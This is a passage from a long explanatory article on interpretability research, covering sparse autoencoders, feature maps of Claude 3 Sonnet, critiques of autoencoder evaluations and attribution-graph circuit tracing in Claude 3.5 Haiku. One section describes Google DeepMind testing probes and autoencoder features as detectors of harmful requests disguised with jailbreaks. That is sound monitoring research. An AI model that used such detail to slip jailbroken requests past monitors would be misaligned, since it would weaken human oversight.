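The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. If the two neurons have activations of 1 and 0, the true explanation is that only feature 1 is active, with an activation of 1. But feature activations of 2, 1 and 1 would produce the same neuron activations, because features 2 and 3 together contribute (−1, 0). Both explanations have zero reconstruction error, but their penalties are λ and 4λ, so training favours the true one. The decoder's columns must all have a length of 1, since otherwise training could shrink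 the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns very long.

Other methods can solve this kind of problem more thoroughly, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might be too strong and recover features that the language model itself couldn't access. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder takes a single step and resembles one of the model's own MLP layers, so its power should be similar. The autoencoder is also trained without the language model's predictions, so if removing a feature changes those predictions in the expected way, that is independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

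### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the neurons' activations for 8 billion tokens, and studied the one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of the 4,096 features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98 per cent among its strongest activations and 25 per cent among its weakest. The feature missed some Arabic tokens, including a common prefix meaning "the", where another Arabic feature was active instead. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they held such features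 at a high value, the model generated text that matched the researchers' interpretation of those features.

Nobody would have found the Arabic feature by looking at single neurons. The researchers checked the twenty examples that activated each neuron most strongly, and Arabic appeared only once among them all. The feature had weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest were negative. The neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Because a passage is usually in one language, the toy results suggest that languages would share neurons.

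The researcher Neel Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and also found many interpretable features. He could explain 4 per cent of the features well with a single neuron and another 4 per cent with two to ten neurons. The remaining 92 per cent were spread over more than ten neurons.

The Arabic feature was easy to test because a computer can recognise the script. To find out whether ordinary features were as clear, one author rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, not only the strongest. He scored each one out of 14, based on his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and their effects on the output. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't suggest what it represented. The median score for the features was 12, counting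 each range of activation separately.

This is a large difference, but it comes from one person's judgement of 162 features and neurons. The researchers had also left out 460 features that were never or almost never active. Larger tests with Anthropic's model Claude supported the result. Claude labelled features and neurons, then used the labels to judge which tokens each one made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

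Some of the patterns an autoencoder finds might come from the text rather than the network. To test this, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the result. It produced many features for single words, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. They also trained a second language model from a different random starting point. For the typical feature, the closest match in the second model had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

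Interference also appeared in the results. The Arabic feature had a close match in the second model, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Both made Arabic tokens more likely, but each also had small effects on thousands of other tokens. These small effects differed so much that the overall correlation between the two features' effects was only 0.23. The researchers attributed most of the small effects to overlapping directions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes the weights that result from such overlap as a central issue for explaining a model's connections in general rather than on one example. Even with the right features, researchers still have to work out which connections between them matter.

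The features also left part of the layer unexplained. Replacing the MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction worsened the model's predictions by 21 per cent as much as removing the layer did, so the features preserved 79 per cent of what the layer contributed. With 131,072 features, the autoencoder preserved 94.5 per cent. But the reconstruction uses the exact activation of every feature, including those nobody can interpret. Using activations predicted from the features' written labels, as OpenAI had done for neurons, would be a more demanding test. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this for 100,000 features would cost at least $12,500 for one 4,096-token passage.

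### How features split

The size of the feature list affected which features the autoencoder learned. With 512 features, it had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

The three base64 features responded to different things, although they looked like duplicates at first. One was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The digit feature made the model less likely to predict that another digit would come next. This was useful because the model's tokens usually combine neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is unlikely to precede another digit. The third feature responded to strings that encoded ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

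Features for common words also split, and one of the larger lists had more than a hundred that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing made words such as "denominator" more likely, while a more specific one for machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Features from a shorter list could merge as well as split in a longer one, so they didn't form a simple family tree.

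Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the study for general readers, compares the length of the list of features to a knob that sets the resolution. A short list gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, and a long one shows finer distinctions. On this view, it doesn't matter much that nobody knows the correct number of features.

But the sparsity penalty could also create distinctions that the network doesn't make. Suppose the network stores "the" and "physics" as directions at right angles, both active at a strength of 1. Listing them as two features gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for "the, in a physics text", pointing midway between them, can reconstruct the same activations at a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the list is long enough to include this feature, adding it lowers the penalty, even though the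 network may not have it.

Bricken and colleagues recognised this danger but believed that some of the combined features were real. A network with separate features for "the" and "physics" can only add their effects, raising the scores of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics. A combined feature can raise the scores of just the nouns that follow "the" in physics texts. This benefit might justify the extra feature, but it doesn't show that networks actually learn one.

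Splitting also showed that the toy theory was incomplete. Features in the toy networks mostly spread out evenly because they interfered with one another, but related features in the language model formed tight clusters with similar directions. Bricken and colleagues suspected that this was mainly because the related features had similar effects on the output, as the base64 features did. The toy networks had no such features. They also considered that some features might be continuous ranges rather than single directions. An autoencoder could divide such a range into ever smaller pieces without reaching a final list of features.

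Longer lists are also expensive. For a single layer of 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with a hundred features per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters, and Bricken and colleagues thought that training one could cost more than training the language model. They were still optimistic about using the method on larger models, and Anthropic later tried it on one it had released to the public.

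## Mapping millions of features in a working language model

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) presented the first large map of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, which had gone on sale that March. Bricken's one-layer transformer had encoded very little knowledge of the world, and many researchers had doubted that sparse autoencoders would work, or be affordable, on a model that could write programs and hold a conversation.

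### Building the map

The team trained its autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training took less compute, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to hold the most interesting abstract features. They also suspected that a model often builds one feature across several layers. The stream adds up what all the earlier layers have contributed, so an autoencoder there may find such a feature as a single feature, unless later layers also help to build it.

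Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Before the largest run, they used smaller ones to work out how to divide their computing budget between more features and longer training. The loss fell steadily and predictably as the budget grew. But a low loss only means that a few active features reconstruct the activations well. The researchers admitted that they had no measure of how well the features explain the model, which was their real goal.

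### Checking the labels

One feature in the longest list responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. To measure this, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a more capable model, grade about 1,000 activations for each of four features. The grades ran from 0 (the label has nothing to do with the text) to 3 (the label describes the text cleanly). Strong activations scored well, and higher than weak ones.

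The researchers had chosen those four features because they were easy to grade. A fairer test used 100 features and 100 neurons chosen at random. Opus wrote a label for each and used the label to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. Most features also did not correspond to single neurons. In a random sample, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

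The grades only show whether the concept is present when the feature is active. It is harder to test whether the feature is active when the concept is present, because that requires a fair sample of texts about the concept. As a basic check, the team used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

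The final label for a feature can be far from the first guess. Another feature was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was not active on "rihgt" in an English sentence, which ruled out a general detector of spelling mistakes. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The researchers settled on the label "errors in code", and added that the model probably has many other features for particular kinds of error.

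### Golden Gate Claude

To find out what a feature causes, the researchers held its activation at a value of their choice while the model ran. This amounts to changing the stream *x* to

*x′* = *x* + (*c* − *f*)*d*

where *f* is the feature's normal activation, *c* is the chosen value and *d* is the feature's direction. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

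According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the company ran a 24-hour online research demonstration of a version of Claude with this feature amplified. In his own *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison describes asking it for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color".

This is better evidence than it may look, because the researchers labelled the feature using only texts where it was active, then tested it on prompts where it wasn't. But they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, far outside anything the model would produce by itself. The experiment shows that the direction can push the model towards the bridge, but gives much less evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

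The interventions on code were more specific. When the researchers set the error feature to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a program that had no error. When they set it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function that adds. When the researchers amplified it on a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. A general push towards the topic of addition probably wouldn't produce that answer, so the feature seems to carry information about which operation the program performs.

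### Neighbouring features

Researchers usually measure how close two features are by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Templeton and colleagues found that the bridge feature was close to features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and features for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

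One group of features near the immunology feature concerned weakened immune systems. Features for particular diseases and then for organs lay in one direction from this group, and features for antibodies and vaccines lay in another. Features for legal immunity formed a separate group at some distance from the rest. No one had labelled any of these subjects as related when training the autoencoder.

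The same comparison works between lists of different lengths. The shortest list had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the longest had eleven narrower ones. The longer lists also added new features as well as splitting existing ones. Both had a group of features for earthquakes, and the researchers found nothing like it nearby in the shortest list.

### What the map left out

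The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. A small part of the variance may matter a great deal to the output, so the features don't necessarily explain the same share of the model's behaviour.

Many features were also "dead", the team's term for features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of features were dead in the shortest list, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the longest, which therefore had only about 12 million working features. The longest list had about eight times as many features as the middle one (34 million compared with 4 million), but only a little more than four times as many working features.

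London's boroughs gave a more direct measure. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them and list dozens of streets in many, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent. They gave the model each borough's name, took the five most active features on the last token, had Claude label those features, and asked a person whether any label identified the borough. This method could miss a feature that ranked sixth or had a bad label. The model can also identify something by combining features. As the researchers point out, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together are enough for New York City. Even so, a model that can list a borough's streets presumably represents the borough somehow, and the features the researchers found often didn't show where.

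Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the text. Frequently mentioned chemical elements nearly always had one, and rarely mentioned elements didn't. The chance of a concept having a feature passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the longest list of features, this was roughly one mention in every 12 million tokens. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working features to reach the same chance.

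Making such a list would take an enormous amount of computation. The computation needed for training depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, and Templeton and colleagues expected the text needed to grow in proportion to the number of features. On those assumptions, going from 12 million working features to a billion would take about 83 times as much text and nearly 7,000 times as much computation. The team thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

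### Do the features come from the network?

The map could be accurate even though it was incomplete. Over the next two years, other researchers tested whether the features that autoencoders found really existed in the model.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and erased what they had learned by replacing their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained autoencoders on both the randomized and the original models. A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to judge which tokens activated them. For the largest model, the labels for the randomized versions worked about as well as those for the original. As a control, the researchers gave every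 token new random numbers each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

A likely explanation is that text is already sparse, and a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time. An autoencoder can recover the words from these numbers, and a feature for a single word is easy to label. Bricken's team also saw many single-word features in a network with shuffled weights, but its label scores still differed between that network and the trained one. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models.

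The features differed even though the scores were similar. In the random networks, features tended to be active on one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, they covered a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if the model were building more abstract concepts. Sonnet's error feature is clearly of the second kind, because it is active on different mistakes in different programming languages. So the experiment doesn't discredit that feature, but it does mean that a high average label score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned.

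In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features to look for. When all the features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which allows the same number of active features on every input, recovered 99.9 per cent.

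They then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. All four autoencoders explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. So an autoencoder can explain most of the variance with the wrong features. The at least 65 per cent of variance explained for Sonnet is therefore weak evidence that its autoencoders found the right ones, though real features are not random directions and may be easier or harder to find.

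In a further experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points:

| Test | Ordinary training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
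| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, a successful change might move Paris to Japan while the model still says that Parisians speak French.

Directions kept "near random" can still learn a lot. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58, and scores on the editing test were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary training. Training the directions therefore helps, but autoencoders that could hardly have found the right ones still score surprisingly well on the standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues call their results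 a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Different lists and features with holes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. On one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,072 features shared only about 30 per cent of them. If the network had one true list of features, the autoencoders should have found roughly the same list.

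The older design, with a ReLU and a penalty on the total activation, was more consistent between runs than TopK. Anthropic used that older design on Sonnet, so its map may be more repeatable than the 30 per cent figure implies. TopK was the least consistent design here but by far the most accurate on Korznikov's artificial data. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a feature list is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken as a complete inventory of what the model uses.

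A feature can also stay inactive on some inputs that fit its label. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2025) named this problem absorption. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles, for the word "short". Both are active on "short", and a single combined feature lowers the sparsity penalty, just as it did for "the, in a physics text". But here the combination also damages the general feature. The feature for "short" takes over the information about the first letter, and "starts with S" stays inactive on that word. The label "starts with S" still fits every word on which the feature is active, so nobody looking at those activations would guess that "short" is an exception.

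Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, partly remedy absorption. Such an autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations from the first part of its list of features alone, then from progressively longer parts. The early features therefore have to work without the more specific ones, which discourages them from leaving gaps. In a 2025 review of their own work, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that this fairly small change seems to have reduced absorption substantially.

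### How much worse the model becomes

Like Bricken's team, researchers also measure how much a model's predictions worsen when reconstructions replace the real activations. They usually report this decline as a share of the decline caused by setting the activations to zero, which can be misleading.

Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0, substituting zeros raises it to 10, and substituting the reconstruction raises it to 2.4. The reconstruction then does only 5 per cent as much damage as the zeros, but this percentage is so low because zeros destroy the model. An increase of 0.4 can still separate a strong model from a much weaker one.

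In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI therefore measured what an autoencoder loses in terms of training compute. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced GPT-4's original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Larger autoencoders lost less, so the gap should narrow as they grow. The remaining loss may not matter to someone who only wants to find or change one feature.

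### Google DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

None of these tests shows whether the features are useful. Smith and colleagues, who had put a lot of work into autoencoders, reasoned that if the method was a real advance, it should already do something better than simpler tools. They chose to test it on recognising when a user wants help with something harmful.

The simpler tool was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations. Like a feature, a probe is a single direction, but its weights are learned for one concept, from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The alternative was to build the detector from one or a few autoencoder features.

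The researchers trained the detectors on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts from different sources. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to drop its restrictions. They made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The test prompts used jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

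On this second, unfamiliar set, the linear probe was almost perfect, ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected the features to do better, because a detector made from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that can use every number in the stream. The best single feature couldn't fit the training examples. About twenty features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed about half of the gap.

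Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. A linear probe trained on its reconstructions scored between 0.04 and 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar set than one trained on the real activations. Smith and colleagues were unsure what caused the rest of the problem. The features might be faulty, or "harmful intent" might be a loose human category that the model doesn't store as a few simple concepts. They now doubted that even a perfect autoencoder would necessarily perform best in this comparison.

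The features did help reveal a flaw in the data. One that was among the best at separating the two groups of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless group contained questions. The researchers corrected this before they trained the probe, so the autoencoder contributed to the probe's success. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could expose such flaws too. In their own experiments, features sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to the simple methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they compared them with a stronger alternative.

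Smith and colleagues report that Bricken's team at Anthropic, by contrast, found a slight advantage for features in detecting the misuse of biology when a detector could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. The Sonnet study had also compared features with directions calculated from only a few labelled examples. In most cases, those directions failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where features succeeded.

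Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. That seems a reasonable response to the evidence. If people know what they are looking for and have examples of it, a probe takes fewer resources and usually works better. But a probe can't find concepts they haven't thought of, and finding those was a major reason for making a map. Smith and colleagues still thought features were promising for exploring strange behaviour in models.

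### Circles, curves and small subspaces

Templeton and colleagues had also noted among their limitations that a feature might have more than one dimension. By 2025, Heap and colleagues described it as common to think of features as low-dimensional subspaces, which are small sets of directions that belong together.

The best-known example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from one group showed the seven days in order around a circle. Another group showed the months in the same way, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century along a curve.

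A circle suits the days because it makes arithmetic with them easy. Put Monday at an angle of 0 and space the days evenly, about 51.4 degrees apart. Each day is then a point (cos *θ*, sin *θ*):

Monday = (1, 0)

Tuesday = (0.62, 0.78)

Wednesday = (−0.22, 0.97)

Turning the point by 103 degrees gives the day two days later. This takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday, with no special rule for the end of the week. With seven unrelated directions, a network would need to learn each answer separately.

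The researchers tested whether models use the circle in their calculations, since it could have been only a by-product of how people write about the days. They asked two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they moved the point on the circle to the position of another day, the models' answers tended to change accordingly. This is evidence that the models use the circle for this task, but it doesn't show how many other concepts have a similar shape.

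Years don't repeat, so they don't have to form a closed circle. A straight line would keep them in order, yet they lie on a curve, possibly because later neurons work with weighted sums. Along a straight line, a weighted sum is always highest at one end, so a neuron could respond most to 1900 or to 1999, but never to 1950. If the line bends into an arc, 1950 can be the furthest point in some direction, and a neuron can respond most to it.

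In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in a small subspace, and a family of autoencoder features divides the curve into overlapping stretches. Attention heads rotate the curve to compare this number with the line width. The curve shows that the features all measure a single quantity, whereas a list of the features alone would show many detectors for different ranges of length.

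Both studies used autoencoder features to find the shape. Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn tried a method without them in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025). It rotates the coordinates of the activations and divides them into blocks, then adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. If a block holds just one variable, such as the current topic, inputs with the same topic should bunch together there, even if they differ in other ways. In GPT-2, the blocks matched variables in circuits that researchers had already worked out. The largest models they tried had about 2 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on a model like Sonnet.

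Shapes of this kind might also explain some of the disagreement between training runs. An autoencoder has to cover a curve with a limited number of straight directions, and those directions can be placed in many ways. One run might place a feature at 1950 and the next at 1947 and 1953. The two runs would share few features, although both would describe the same curve.

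## Tracing how groups of features produce an answer

Even a complete and accurate list of features wouldn't explain how a model reaches an answer. When Claude completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas, Texas, capital cities and Austin are all active. We would expect this if the model first identified the state and then recalled its capital. But the model could also have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, in which case the Texas features might have no effect on the output.

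To find out which is true, researchers need to know how the features affect one another. A circuit is a set of features, neurons or other parts that carry out a task together, along with the connections between them.

### A circuit of attention heads

In 2023, Wang and colleagues published one of the first circuits found in a language model. The circuit uses 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, at the end of the sentence, use this to turn attention away from "John". The last heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

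A whole attention head may do quite different things in other texts, so we can't infer what it does in general from its role in this circuit. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wanted smaller units that they could label, so in *Circuit Tracing* they built circuits out of features. They drew these circuits as attribution graphs, which show how much each feature influenced the others on one prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

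### Replacing the neurons with features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in the model as features. If researchers train one before an MLP layer and another after it, the layer's neurons still lie between the two sets of features. Each neuron applies its activation function to a sum, so the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else in that sum. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the layer. It turns the layer's input into a few active features and uses them to predict the layer's output.

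Ameisen's team used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own MLP layer and of every later one. For the third layer, the calculation is

*a*₃ = JumpReLU(*W*₃*x*₃)

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃

Here *x*₃ is the state of the residual stream at layer 3, *W*₃ is the encoder's weight matrix and *a*₃ is the list of feature activations. JumpReLU keeps a total that is above a threshold and sets any other to zero. The predicted output of the MLP layer is *ŷ*₃, and *D*₁₃ holds the weights with which the features of layer 1 contribute to layer 3. Training is much like that of a sparse autoencoder, except that the features have to predict the outputs of all the MLP layers. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

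Letting features write to later layers makes the graphs much shorter. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features only activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But the separate transcoders had also shown features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph left out. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

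The researchers replaced all the MLP layers with the transcoder and called the result a replacement model. They tested it on a small 18-layer model, using tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's about half the time. Small errors in early layers grow in later layers.

To explain a specific answer, the researchers therefore corrected the replacement model for that one prompt. At each layer and position, they added an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also fixed the attention patterns, which set how much each head draws from each position, at their values in the original model. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as Claude, but only because the researchers added back whatever was missing. The error terms influence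 later features, but nobody can label them or trace where they came from.

Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs of this kind without transcoders, using the model's own neurons and ignoring weak activations. They found that features scored much better than neurons on their measures of interpretability. Researchers revisited this comparison in 2026.

### From millions of connections to a diagram

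With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's influence on a later one is a simple product:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, so it contributes 2. If a feature for the word "state" contributes 0.6, an error term contributes 0.4 and another feature contributes −0.5, the total is 2.5. The Texas feature's activation is then 2.5, provided that this total is above the threshold. The connections in the graph therefore account for all of each feature's activation, although part of it may come from error terms.

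Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers removed those that mattered least to the answer. They converted the inputs to each feature into shares that add up to 1, then multiplied the shares along each path. If Texas features supply 0.4 of the input to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and that feature supplies 0.5 of the input to the output "Austin", the path has a strength of 0.2. A direct connection from the Texas features to the output with a share of 0.1 would raise their total influence to 0.3. Removing the features with the least influence typically cut the number of features by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remained.

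The researchers then grouped related features by hand into larger nodes, which they call supernodes. In one prompt, the word "Digital" activated three features, each for different capitalisation or contexts. Because the prompt asked for an acronym, only the word's first letter, D, mattered, and the three features had the same effects. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked for every case.

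Grouping is necessary partly because features split into narrower ones. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a general feature for saying "during" would be, but there was none. Grouping the narrower features makes the diagram readable, but a person has to judge which differences to ignore.

The finished diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the same features in Claude and checked whether the other features and the output changed as expected from the diagram. They chose their labels and groups before seeing these results.

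### From Dallas to Austin

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for the word "state", activate a group of features for Texas. One of the Texas features is mainly about Texas law and government, which doesn't matter for this question. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capital cities in general. The Texas group and this "say a capital" group both raise the score of "Austin", directly and through features that promote that word in particular.

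Dallas also connects directly to the "say Austin" features, so the model uses both a path through Texas and a shortcut that skips the state.

Normally, Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98 per cent. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features also became inactive, while the "say a capital" features changed little. The model's top answers became Albany and Sacramento, at about a third each. This makes sense because the prompt still asked for a state capital, but the model had lost the information about which state. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model no longer answered with a capital.

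These results fit the diagram, but swapping the state was a more direct test of the middle step. The researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland and noted which California features were active. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". They did the same with features from four other prompts, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

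| Features in place of Texas | City in the prompt they came from | Amplification | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Later parts of the model must be finding the capital of whatever place the middle features represent, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain these answers. This also worked for a province, a country and an empire, but only when the researchers amplified the new features much more. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling an American state.

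The tests have weaknesses. The researchers used unnaturally strong activations, and they usually tried an intervention at several layers and reported the result from the layer with the largest effect. They also held the MLP outputs at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer had to respond as the graph predicted. Only the later features and the final answer were real tests of the graph. Lindsey's team therefore regard the effect on the answer as the most important evidence, and the swaps succeeded in changing the answer.

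### Planning a rhyme

The researchers also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and choose a suitable word only at the end.

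These features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like a starving". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead. When they suppressed both candidates there and added a feature for "green" from another poem, 73 per cent of new lines ended in "green". Adding the feature on any token other than the line break had no effect.

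The team then added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this "powerful evidence" that models may think more than one word ahead.

The evidence supports planning in a limited sense, since the model represents possible endings in advance and uses them to choose the words that lead up to them. This doesn't mean that the model has settled on one ending. When it wrote 500 second lines without intervention, 22 per cent ended in "rabbit", 34 per cent in "habit" and 34 per cent in "it". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model wasn't planning or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

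### Adding 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses several paths at once. One finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which responds to that pair. That feature then activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and activates a feature for sums near 92. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

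The researchers could test features more thoroughly on arithmetic than on poetry, because they could run every possible question of this kind. They plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for the size of the answer shows up as a diagonal band, and one for last digits as a regular grid.

The lookup-table features exist for a mathematical reason. Suppose a single feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, its total is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, along with a constant. The totals therefore have to satisfy

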